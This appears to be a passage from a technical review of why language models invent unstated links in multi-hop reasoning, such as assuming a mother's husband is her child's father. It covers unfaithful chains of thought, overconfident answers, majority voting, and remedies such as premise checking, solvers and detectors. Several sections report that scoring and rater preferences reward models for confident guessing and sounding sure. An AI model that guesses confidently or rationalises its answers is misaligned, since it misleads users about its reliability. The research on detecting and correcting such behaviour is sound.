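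The inserted fact was also unnecessary. Every model had already solved every problem, so it could ignore the fact and return to a method that worked. In the family text, however, the invented link fills a real gap, and without it the model has to give a more complicated answer or abstain.

Finally, the study judged recovery by the final answer, so a model could keep a false premise and still pass if the premise did not affect the result. Under the answer keys of some family benchmarks, a model could pass even if the false premise determined the result.

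The study therefore shows that reasoning models can often reject an obvious intrusion, but it gives little evidence of how often they reject a plausible link they invented themselves. The self-corrections in the graph puzzles are closer to the second case, but nobody counted them.

### Telling the two explanations apart

The two explanations predict different results if researchers interrupt the reasoning, edit it or change the question:

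| Test | If the link comes first | If the answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the reasoning just before "Daniel is Tom's father" and ask for the answer | The model doesn't yet favour "grandmother" | It already favours "grandmother" |
| Change "father" to "stepfather" in the reasoning and let the model continue | The answer becomes "step-grandmother" | The answer stays "grandmother" |
| Ask whether Ruth is Tom's grandmother and, separately, whether she is his step-grandmother | Daniel is Tom's father in both chains of thought | Daniel's role changes to suit the answer |

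*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) used a version of the interruption test, cutting the reasoning after each sentence to see whether the answer was still changing. An early answer would not show that the answer came before the link, because the model may have inferred internally that Daniel is Tom's father before writing it down. The implanted false memories described earlier show that a stored link can change an answer without appearing in the text.

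Getting the same answer with and without a chain of thought is not a reliable sign that a model is rationalising. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers stayed the same mostly when models had strong beliefs about the question, but unfaithful reasoning was more common when their beliefs were weak.

Editing the link gives more direct evidence about its effect, but the act of editing may itself change the model's behaviour. Kang, Musker and colleagues warn in *Schrödinger's CoT* that measuring a chain of thought's effect this way alters the effect. For example, a model that writes "wait" after the link is changed to "stepfather" is responding partly to the interruption.

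Changing the question avoids this problem because it does not alter the reasoning. This adapts Arcuschin and colleagues' method to a text, and the test is whether the model invents the same link when that link no longer supports the answer it leans towards. Heyman and Zylberberg's graph puzzles provide some evidence of this kind. Models invented edges even where these could not have justified an answer of "impossible", which suggests that in those puzzles the link often came before the answer. No published study appears to have made the same comparison for family relationships that a text leaves open.

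## Why the wrong answer is stated with confidence

When a model answers that Ruth is Tom's grandmother, its "confidence" can mean any of the following:

- Answer probability is the probability the model computes for "grandmother" as opposed to alternatives such as "step-grandmother".
- Stated confidence is what the model writes about its own certainty, such as "I am 95% sure".
- Tone is the impression a reader gets from phrases such as "clearly" or "it follows that".

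These can differ. A model might compute a probability of 0.6 for "grandmother" and still write "Ruth is clearly Tom's grandmother".

Calibration is the match between how sure a model is and how often it is right. It applies to the two kinds of confidence that have a number. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To calculate the expected calibration error, a common measure, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The error is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

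### Where the doubt goes

The doubtful step in the opening example is "Daniel is Tom's father". The next step, from there to "grandmother", is almost certain. The overall probability of an answer takes both steps into account:

```
P(answer) = Σ P(answer | premise) × P(premise)
```

The sum runs over the premises the model might write. Suppose, for illustration, that it writes "father" 80% of the time and "stepfather" 20% of the time. It then answers "grandmother" with probability 0.99 after "father" and 0.05 after "stepfather":

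```
P(grandmother) = 0.99 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.802
```

Once the model has written "father", however, the probability of "grandmother" is 0.99. The model was uncertain only when choosing between "father" and "stepfather", so anyone who looks only at the probability of the final word will miss that uncertainty. If a chain involved two such guesses and they were independent, the model would have only about a 64% chance of writing both, but the last step could still have a probability of 0.99.

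A confidence of 80% might correctly reflect how often a mother's husband is her child's father, but it would not justify the answer, because the question is what this text establishes about Tom.

*DualStake* (2026) provides some evidence that the doubt is easier to detect before the model answers. It compares research agents' confidence in their evidence with their confidence in their answers (research agents are models that search for information over many steps). Across four models and eight sets of questions, confidence in the evidence was the more reliable signal. Altering a model's internal state at the point where it rated the evidence also changed its confidence in the answer much more than altering the state at the answer did.

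A model's own earlier output can also raise the probability it assigns to its answers without making them more accurate. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B repeatedly reasoned about and answered 200 visual mathematics problems with its previous attempts in its context. After one round, the probability it assigned to its answers rose almost to 1, but accuracy did not improve.

### Calibration over many steps

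This kind of overconfidence can grow worse over a long task. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) tracked calibration through long answers made up of separately checkable parts. With the model's average token probability as the measure of confidence, calibration error rose from about 0.2 near the beginning to above 0.5 near the end. Some methods of adjusting the probabilities afterwards prevented most of this increase.

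The confidence that models state can also be too high. *Last Step Matters* (2026) asked agents how confident they were during long tasks. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77%, but they succeeded only 31% of the time. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, still more than twice the success rate.

For multi-hop questions, *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) defined overconfidence behaviourally, as stopping the search before finding enough evidence. Accuracy was 61.5% in overconfident runs and 74.2% in well-calibrated ones. Several models became more overconfident as the number of hops rose to four, GPT-5 most of all, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed the best calibrated. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) reports that partial evidence can make confident hallucinations more common. This is relevant to the text about Ruth and Tom, which gives most of a family tree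 but omits the link needed to answer the question.

Reasoning for longer doesn't reliably correct overconfidence. In an example from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", but 2005 was wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) for the finding that reasoning models become more overconfident as they reason more deeply.

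Expressions of doubt aren't a reliable warning either. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 chains of thought from 15 models. Training models to think made them acknowledge uncertainty more often, but these acknowledgements were often unrelated, or negatively related, to whether the answer was correct. Words such as "wait" may help a model recover from an inserted error, as described earlier, but readers can't use them to identify wrong answers.

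### Why training rewards a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give two explanations for confident errors. The first concerns initial training on text. A model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from a general pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. This explanation has little bearing on Tom, a made-up boy whose father couldn't be identified from any amount of training data.

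Kalai and colleagues' second explanation, which applies directly here, is that most tests reward guessing. These tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined were scored this way. Developers who select and train models to do well on such tests will tend to produce models that guess.

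As a remedy, they propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

```
p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)
```

This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when p is greater than t. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, the rule works out as follows:

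| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | "I don't know" |

(The paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

An invented premise can make this rule fail. If the model uses the 0.99 from its last step instead of the 0.80 that includes the uncertainty about Daniel, it will answer even at a threshold of 0.9. The rule also gives abstention zero points. When the text does not settle the question, abstention is the correct answer and should earn full marks, as it does in the missing-answer tests described earlier.

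Later work has tried changing the training reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) had models state a numerical confidence after reasoning, and combined the usual reward for a correct answer with a Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. For answers that are right 80% of the time, always stating 99% gives an average score of about 0.196, while stating 80% gives 0.16. This training improved calibration and kept accuracy high, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

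The improvement has limits. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that, even after such training, models stated only a few different confidence values and used the same ones for right and wrong answers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), rewarding correct, declined and wrong answers differently reduced wrong answers but did not increase right ones. That would be enough when a family text has a gap, because the model needs only to stop guessing.

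### Questions about images that are not there

OpenAI tested how models handle missing input by removing all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. *Introducing GPT-5* reports that o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with thinking on (gpt-5-thinking), which the *GPT-5 System Card* lists as o3's successor. OpenAI suggests that reasoning models may learn to be overconfident about uncertain answers because training rewards it.

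The smaller models in the same series show a similar change. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a companion article to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 1% for its predecessor, o4-mini.

These results show that a developer can greatly reduce confident guessing from one model to the next. But a missing image should be much easier to notice than a missing link, because the whole image is gone, whereas the text about Ruth and Tom contains every name in the question and a plausible way to connect them. Some 2026 Qwen models still answered about 80% of multi-hop questions when a necessary fact was missing (see the section on tests of faithfulness).

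### The sibling puzzle

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) gave a well-known demonstration of confident error in *Alice in Wonderland*. They told models that Alice has N brothers and M sisters, then asked how many sisters her brother has. The expected answer is M + 1, because Alice is also her brother's sister. They tested four pairs of small values for N and M, running each at least 30 times per model and prompt type.

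Most models gave the right answer less than 20% of the time. GPT-4o did best, at 65%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 43%. The numbers in the question made a surprising difference. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost always wrong when she had one brother and four sisters.

Nezhurina and colleagues tested whether the models lacked a basic skill by asking easier questions about the same kind of family, such as how many brothers Alice's sister has or how many girls there are in total. The models usually answered these correctly, including some that had failed the original puzzle every time. They could evidently handle the words and the arithmetic, but did not reliably count Alice among her brother's sisters.

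*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reprints a wrong response that correctly counts Alice's four sisters as her brother's sisters, but concludes that he has only four, overlooking Alice herself. This error omits a relationship rather than inventing one. The response also states that the model double-checked the reasoning and found no mistakes.

Other wrong answers were worded just as confidently. One from Command R+ described its conclusion as "straightforward and clear", and one from Claude 3 Opus included a statement that it had found no mistakes. Some prompts asked the models to double-check their work, which may have encouraged such remarks. Nezhurina and colleagues give examples of this confident tone but do not count how often it occurred.

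The expected answer also assumes that all the siblings have the same parents, which the text doesn't say. If Alice's brother had a half-sister who was not related to Alice, he would have more than M + 1 sisters. A later version about friends avoids this problem by stating that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends.

Reasoning models do much better, though the published results do not cover the leading models of late 2026. In a revised version of the study, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), o3-mini and o1-preview averaged above 70% on three variants, including the one about friends. The largest conventional models scored well below 20%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 59% on the friends variant, and its accuracy still varied greatly with the numbers used.

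The original puzzle is no longer a good test because it has been public since 2024. Nezhurina and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of it, and accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most of the number pairs. The model still did poorly on a similar puzzle about Alice and a brother named Bob.

### How an assured tone affects readers

Models may state wrong answers confidently partly because of the human ratings used in training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model can get a higher reward by sounding sure.

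A confident tone also makes readers less likely to report mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one explanation of a moral judgement about an image and a short text. Some explanations contained a deliberate error, and the wording was hedged, neutral or confident. Confident wording reduced the odds that a participant would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, while trust in the system hardly changed.

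Participants noticed 66% of invented details but only 39% of omitted steps, so an omission like the one in the sibling puzzle may be especially easy to miss. The 66% figure may overstate how often people notice invented details outside the study, because participants could compare the details with a picture and were asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error. "Daniel is Tom's father" contradicts nothing in the original text, so an ordinary reader may not think to check it.

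### When repeated answers agree

A common way to check an answer is to ask the model the same question several times and take the most frequent response. This method, called self-consistency or majority voting, removes occasional mistakes but makes frequent ones more likely to win. Suppose a model either invents Tom's father and answers "grandmother" or correctly abstains, and each attempt is independent. The table shows how often "grandmother" would be the final answer:

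| Chance of the invention in one attempt | Vote of 5 | Vote of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 21.3% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 78.7% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 99.6% |

If a model invents the link in most attempts, voting over more attempts makes the wrong answer look more certain. Nezhurina and colleagues found that when Alice had four sisters in the sibling puzzle, the models' most common answer was four, so voting would not have corrected the error. Voting may also fail in graph colouring, where models invented some edges much more often than others.

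*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied errors that a model repeats in all 15 additional attempts. Semantic entropy, a method for detecting errors, measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. According to Althoubi's account of the study, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.88 for errors that varied between attempts but only 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, for errors repeated every time.

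Althoubi tested whether reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, using Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters with thinking on and off. The measure was the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem match:

```
C = Σ n_a × (n_a − 1) / (n × (n − 1))
```

Here n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is the number of those that give answer a. If five of six wrong answers are "grandmother" and the other is "aunt", C is 20/30, or about 0.67. Thinking raised C in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. For the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, C rose from 0.30 to 0.49.

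Voting was still useful. Thinking also reduced, from 37% to 14%, the share of problems that the models usually got wrong, and on the mathematics set, voting corrected about a quarter of the remaining errors with or without thinking. But giving more weight to confident answers did not help. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none was reliably better than an ordinary vote.

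Asking different models may not help either, because they can make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that learned from similar writing about families may likewise agree that Daniel is Tom's father.

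## Checking premises and extracting relations before reasoning

Majority voting can't remove an invented link that appears in most of a model's attempts, so other remedies deal with the links themselves. Some check the reasoning after the model writes it, some extract the relationships from the text before any reasoning begins, and some change how developers train the model. A remedy works on the text about Ruth and Tom if it would expose the claim that Daniel is Tom's father as invented.

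### Tracing each step to its premises

To check a step in a long chain of thought, a reader has to know which earlier statements it relies on. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, have a language model find these statements first. They define the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier statements that is enough to verify it. If F(s | P) is 1 when a checker can verify step s from the set P alone, and 0 otherwise, then P is the premise set when

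```
F(s | P) = 1, and F(s | P without p) = 0 for every p in P
```

The procedure has three stages:

1. For each step, a language model lists the premises.
2. The model checks the step by itself for arithmetic mistakes, then checks whether it follows from its premises. It doesn't see the rest of the reasoning.
3. A program follows the links between steps and marks any step that is correct in itself but has a faulty premise.

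Mukherjee and colleagues call the errors found in the third stage accumulation errors. They are the propagation errors of earlier sections under another name.

If the sentences of the context count as steps, the family example looks like this:

| Step | Statement | Premises | Verdict of a strict checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth is Daniel's mother | Given | Correct |
| 2 | Daniel is married to Elena | Given | Correct |
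| 3 | Elena is Tom's mother | Given | Correct |
| 4 | Daniel is Tom's father | 2 and 3 | Does not follow |
| 5 | Ruth is Tom's grandmother | 1 and 4 | Follows, but from a faulty premise |

Strictly speaking, step 4 has no premise set, because nothing before it is enough to verify it. A language model would probably still list steps 2 and 3 as its premises. Step 4 then passes if the checker accepts that a mother's husband is her child's father, and step 5 passes as well. The premise links show the checker which inference to check, but a checker that has learned the same association as the original model may wrongly accept it.

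Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on school and competition mathematics, using solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers reviewed 71 samples and disagreed with four premise labels and five error labels.

Finding the premises was the easier part. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o found 89% to 98% of them, depending on the problem set. Showing the checker only the premises, rather than the whole solution, raised the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points, according to the paper's summary. The full results are more varied. Qwen 2.5 72B gained 17 points on school problems, but Llama 3.1 8B lost 5 on competition problems.

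For solutions to school problems with a wrong final answer, the percentages of steps classified correctly were:

| Type of step | GPT-4o, whole solution | GPT-4o, premises only | Llama 3.1 70B, whole solution | Llama 3.1 70B, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.8 | 94.2 | 96.8 | 88.8 |
| Wrong in itself | 48.2 | 55.1 | 60.9 | 75.3 |
| Correct in itself, but from a faulty premise | 13.2 | 44.9 | 12.0 | 57.5 |

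The largest gains are in the last row, where the program does much of the classification once the checker has found the original error. The middle row matters more for an invented premise, since "Daniel is Tom's father" is the original error. GPT-4o still missed or misclassified 45% of such steps.

The method also produces more false alarms. On competition problems with a correct final answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% to 92% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 96% to 78%. The method also needs three queries per step, one to find the premises and two to check the step, so a chain of 20 steps needs about 60 queries.

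GPT-4o classified 87% of steps correctly in solutions where the researchers planted an error, but only 65% in solutions where Llama made its own mistakes. This supports the earlier suspicion that tests with inserted errors overstate how easily models would catch their own invented premises.

### Adding a fact-checker and a solver

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) build premise trees with the same mapping method but use outside tools for the checks. Their system splits the reasoning into sentences and discards those without a checkable claim, such as "Let us consider this approach". A fact-checking tool then searches the web for evidence about each remaining sentence. For the logical check, a language model translates a step and its premises into formulas, and a program called Z3 tests whether the step follows from the premises. Users see the result as a diagram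 and can trace a faulty step back to its source.

Z3 should reject "Daniel is Tom's father", because it does not follow from Daniel being married to Elena and Elena being Tom's mother. Z3 would accept the claim only if the translation added a rule that a mother's husband is the father of her children. The web search is less useful here because the system flags a claim as a factual error when it finds no evidence, and there is no evidence online about a made-up family. It would probably flag the invented link, but it could also flag "Ruth is Daniel's mother" for the same reason.

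Chen and colleagues tested the system on 13 chains of thought with 1,171 checkable sentences, which human annotators had labelled. They compared it with a prompt that simply asks whether each sentence contains an error. Both methods used GPT-5. In the table, precision is the share of flagged sentences that really are errors, recall is the share of errors that the method flags, and F1 combines the two:

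| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise tree, web search and solver | 0.306 | 0.801 | 0.386 |
| Simple prompt | 0.432 | 0.658 | 0.470 |

The more elaborate system missed fewer errors, but about seven in ten of its warnings were false. One likely reason is that Z3 rejects a step for any unstated assumption, and ordinary reasoning contains many harmless ones. Chen and colleagues argue that a false alarm is less harmful to a user than a missed error. That is reasonable when someone is reviewing a long chain of thought with the diagram's help, but so many false warnings would be a serious problem in a system that automatically discarded any answer with a warning.

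One participant used the diagram to trace an error in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about baseball statistics from 1977. The model had first qualified a figure with "but I'm not sure", then restated it as fact without new evidence. Other participants wanted the system to distinguish missing evidence from contradicting evidence, the difference that the fourth sentence makes in the family example.

### Detectors that read a model's attention

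Other detectors look for signs of hallucination in the model's internal activity. The two examples below work with knowledge graphs, which are databases of links between people, places and things. A program retrieves some of these links and puts them in the prompt, and the model answers from them.

Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, calculate two scores while the model writes its answer. The first compares how much attention goes to the shortest path of links between the question and the answer with how much goes to everything else:

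```
path reliance = (share of attention on the path) − (share on everything else)
```

The median path reliance score was 0.73, meaning about 86% of the attention went to the path. The second score, semantic alignment, measures how closely the model's vectors for the answer resemble its vectors for the retrieved links. The hallucination rate was highest (22%) when both scores were below their medians and lowest (5%) when path reliance was low but alignment was high.

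Li and colleagues trained a detector on these scores and some simple features of the answer, such as its length and number of commas. On about 9,900 single-hop questions about films, the detector had an AUC of 0.83 for Llama 2 7B and 0.85 for Qwen2.5 7B. With the internal scores alone, the AUC was only 0.66 and 0.67, so the simple features provided about half of the improvement over guessing. The number of commas may have helped because the answers were lists of names, in which case it would not help with a one-word answer like "grandmother".

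A more serious obstacle to using this detector in practice is that the researchers used the correct answers to find the shortest paths, and a user would not have those answers.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, give a clear example of an unsupported link in this kind of system. The model has to name a business conference sponsored by a company called PLS Inc. According to the retrieved links, MarketMakers is a business conference that PLS sponsors. The model instead chooses Dealmakers Expo, another event PLS sponsors, because its name sounds business-focused. This resembles inferring that Daniel must be Tom's father because he is married to Tom's mother.

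The LUCID detector attaches attention scores to every node and link in the retrieved graph and measures how similar each link is in meaning to the question. A graph neural network, which combines information from neighbouring nodes, then estimates the probability that the response contains a hallucination.

Zhu and colleagues tested LUCID on responses from Qwen2.5-7B in nine combinations of question set and question-answering system. The AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.81 and accuracy from 66% to 79%. Average accuracy was about 73%, only slightly better than the 70% or so that a detector would get by never flagging a response, since human annotators found hallucinations in about 30% of the responses.

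LUCID was more useful for deciding which answers needed a second attempt. When Zhu and colleagues sent only the suspicious questions to the much larger Qwen3-235B, accuracy was on average within about 1% of the accuracy from using the larger model for every question, at less than half the cost. But this helps with an invented link only if the larger model doesn't make the same mistake.

Neither detector identifies which statement in an answer is unsupported. They may also miss the error in the family example, because a model could attend closely to Daniel, Elena and Tom, who all appear in the context, and still invent the link between Daniel and Tom. Both methods need access to a model's internal activity, so outside users can't apply them to closed models.

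### Letting a program do the reasoning

If a model extracts the relationships from a text, an ordinary program can derive the answer. In the 2023 pipeline by Yang and colleagues, described earlier, GPT-3 extracts the relationships and a logic program derives the answer.

The pipeline worked well when the sentences were simple. It scored 92.9% on five-hop questions in StepGame, a benchmark about the relative positions of objects, while a slightly newer version of GPT-3 that wrote out its own chain of thought scored 35%. Yang and colleagues reviewed 108 disagreements between their system and the benchmark's labels and found that the labels were wrong in 107.

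Family stories were harder to translate. The pipeline answered 363 of 400 corrected CLUTRR stories correctly. Of the 37 wrong answers, 16 came from mistakes in the data and 21 from GPT-3's translations. In one story, the siblings Watt and Celestine asked their mother whether they could play in the pool, and GPT-3 recorded a mother–child link between Watt and Celestine.

A solver can't repair a mistake like this because it treats every extracted link as fact. It would put the siblings in different generations and then use valid steps to derive wrong relationships from that error. An invented link, such as the one from Daniel to Tom, causes the same problem.

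A solver with correct rules prevents errors in composing relations, but not errors in extracting them from the text. It may also make the result look more trustworthy, because every step after extraction has a formal derivation.

### Following several paths

*Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues, 2024) presents Path-of-Thoughts, a method meant to reduce the damage from extraction errors. A language model extracts the whole graph in one query, and a program then finds every path between the two people in the question. A solver or another model derives an answer from each path separately. If one path includes a wrong link, another may still lead to the right answer.

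A later revision of the paper added results for newer models. These are the percentages of correct answers on CLUTRR:

| Model | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | Yang and colleagues' method | Path-of-Thoughts with a solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5 | 57.6 | 56.7 | 67.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.9 | 57.4 | 67.3 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 28.6 | 55.2 | 2.3 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 73.2 | 70.2 | 44.0 | 72.3 |

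Path-of-Thoughts helped GPT-4o and GPT-5 at minimal effort a great deal, but at medium effort, GPT-5 did slightly better with a plain prompt. The case for separate extraction is therefore weaker for models that already reason at length. (The very low scores for Yang and colleagues' method with GPT-5 suggest that something went wrong in the translation, because its logical rules had not changed.)

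A graph may still be worth having because people can inspect it. On three-hop StepGame questions with GPT-4o, the solver version also used fewer tokens (about 1,400) than a chain-of-thought prompt with worked examples (2,500), though more than a plain prompt (about 450).

Zhang and colleagues also added seven kinds of error to graphs from CLUTRR. One kind was an extra link between two people on the correct path. Of the seven, this is the closest to inventing the premise "Daniel is Tom's father". For every kind of error, following paths separately worked at least as well as giving the solver the whole graph, and it worked much better for this one.

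That result is limited because the added errors never changed the correct path, and the method could return several answers and get full marks if any of them matched the key. An invented link could therefore produce a wrong answer alongside the right one without lowering the score, and someone asking what Ruth is to Tom would still have to choose between them.

The protection also depends on having more than one path. With GPT-4o, 697 of the 1,048 stories produced only one path, and another 39 produced none. In the family example, the stated links give a single path from Ruth to Tom. If an extraction adds the link from Daniel to Tom, it creates a second, shorter path, and disagreement between the two answers could serve as a warning. But if a rule makes every mother's husband a father, both paths lead to "grandmother", so there is no warning.

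### Listing the facts in the prompt

In *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents*, Kumar and Rana (2025) propose a simpler version of extraction that needs no solver. They first prompt the model to list the entities, the properties that can change, the possible actions and the constraints, without proposing a solution. They then prompt it to solve the problem using only this list.

For the family text, the list should contain four people and three relationships. If the model adds "Daniel is Tom's father", a reader can see that none of the three sentences supports it. The same claim would be much harder to find in several pages of reasoning. But if nobody checks the list, the invented relationship stays in it, and the second prompt instructs the model to rely on it. Kumar and Rana acknowledge that mistakes in the list carry over into the solution.

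Their evidence is weak. They selected examples of planning tasks and logic puzzles, ran them on several models, and rated the results themselves. They judged unstated assumptions to be "frequent" with a chain of thought and "rare" with their method, but give no counts. None of the listed tasks involves family relationships.

### What consistency rules can catch

SymbolicThought, the tool introduced in the first section, uses a program to check the extracted relationships against one another. A language model extracts them several times, and the program keeps those that recur often enough. This filter removes occasional inventions but, like majority voting, can keep an invention that the model repeats often.

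The program then applies seven types of rule. Four of them add links that others imply. These are the symmetry, inversion and composition rules from the first section, and hierarchy, by which a specific relationship also counts as a more general one. For example, a brother is also a sibling. The other three types find conflicts:

- Incompatible: one relationship rules out another between the same two people. Daniel can't be both Elena's husband and her brother.
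- Asymmetric: a relationship can't hold in both directions. If Ruth is Daniel's mother, Daniel can't be Ruth's mother or father.
- Exclusive: a person can have a relationship with only one other person, such as a husband with his wife.

When two links conflict, the program retrieves relevant passages and gives the model a multiple-choice question about which link is right. Zhao and colleagues chose this format because the models often got both links wrong when asked to reflect on them freely.

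On 19 stories, biographies, news reports and historical texts, the rules raised GPT-4.1's F1 for extracting relationships from 33.4 to 37.9, and GPT-4o-mini's from 9.9 to 18.8. Asking GPT-4.1 to criticise and revise its own work lowered its score to 25.5. A program that applies fixed rules seems to check these extractions better than the model itself does, though an F1 of 37.9 is still low.

The rules are well suited to the two weaknesses Zhao and colleagues observed. The composition rule can supply a missed in-law relationship, such as by inferring that a son's wife is a daughter-in-law. The asymmetry rule can reveal a reversed link, but only if the graph also contains the correct link. Worked examples and extra instructions did little to help the models get the direction of links right.

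Composition can also spread an error. If the graph wrongly contains "Daniel is Tom's father" and Ruth is Daniel's mother, the program may add that Ruth is Tom's grandmother. Zhao and colleagues prove that a finite number of operations can turn the extracted graph into the correct one, but their proof assumes the model extracted no false links.

The next table applies ordinary consistency rules, including one about gender, to possible errors in the family graph:

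| Error in the graph | Conflicting information | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth is male and is Tom's grandmother | A grandmother is female | Yes |
| Daniel is Elena's brother | Daniel is married to Elena | Yes, if the marriage is also in the graph |
| Daniel is Ruth's father | Ruth is Daniel's mother | Yes, if the correct link is also in the graph |
| Daniel is Tom's father, in a text that names another father | Each child has one biological father | Yes |
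| Daniel is Tom's father, in the original text | None | No |
| Daniel is Tom's father, in the text where Elena meets Daniel after Tom's birth | The order of events | Only if the rules cover time |

The original invention passes because consistency is too weak a test. To test whether the text implies a claim, a program can add the opposite of the claim to the text and look for a contradiction:

```
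Consistent:  text + claim          → no contradiction
Implied:     text + "not" claim    → contradiction
```

The claim "Daniel is Tom's father" passes the first test but fails the second. A program could catch this error by extracting the stated relations separately from the model's reasoning and checking whether they imply each claim in that reasoning. This would still require accurate extraction and rules that allow for stepfamilies.

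### Training on made-up worlds

Better training could leave fewer errors to catch. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on problems generated by programs. Each training set had 10,000 problems. One set used PhantomWiki, with 25 fictional people in each world and questions of up to nine hops. The others contained family trees, arithmetic stories and puzzles about truth-tellers and liars.

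The researchers trained the models using reinforcement learning with a reward based on the final answer. They then tested them on 500 multi-hop questions from each of five datasets, with irrelevant paragraphs mixed into the context. After training on PhantomWiki, Qwen3-0.6B's F1 rose by 56% to 131% relative to its starting value.

The skill evidently transferred from fictional people to questions about the real world. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions improved performance on the synthetic problems but did not transfer in this way. Training on real questions like those in the test still gave the best results, although such questions are more expensive to collect.

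The models' reasoning also contained more correct intermediate answers as training progressed, even though these earned no direct reward. This is encouraging for context faithfulness because a model can't recall facts about people who don't exist, so it has to find the links in the text.

But all the test questions could be answered from the context, so the study can't show whether the models learned to recognise a missing relationship. A model might get better at following stated relationships and still guess when one is absent. The PFaithBench training experiment, described earlier, addressed this by rewarding models for abstaining when the text was incomplete.

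Synthetic families would allow a stricter reward. The program that creates a family records all its links, so it could check every relationship in the chain of thought as well as the answer. Dai and colleagues rewarded their tiny transformers for valid links, whereas Kabra and colleagues scored only the final answer. The program would also need to generate stepfamilies and questions that cannot be answered from the text. Otherwise, training could reward a model for assuming that Daniel is Tom's father.

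### Which errors each remedy can catch

The following comparison is based mainly on how the methods work, because the studies did not test them all on the same errors. "Misread" includes reversing the direction of a link.

| Remedy | Added link | Misread link | Overlooked link | Wrong composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-linked check by a language model | If the checker rejects the assumption | If the checker compares it with the text | Rarely, because there is no sentence to check | Yes, with some misses |
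| Premise tree with a solver | If the translation adds no hidden rule | If the premises include the original sentence | Rarely | Yes, with many false alarms |
| Attention-based detector | May lower confidence in the whole answer | May lower confidence in the whole answer | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Extraction followed by a solver | No, if the extraction contains it | No, if the extraction contains it | Sometimes, when no path connects the people | Prevented if the rules are right |
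| Several paths through the graph | If the paths give different answers | If another path avoids it | If another path avoids the gap | Prevented if a solver has the right rules |
| Consistency rules | Only if it conflicts with another link | Only if it conflicts with another link | If other links imply it | If the result conflicts with another link |
| Listing the facts first | If a reader checks the list | If a reader checks the list | If a reader checks the list | No |
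| Training on synthetic problems | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | Not measured separately |
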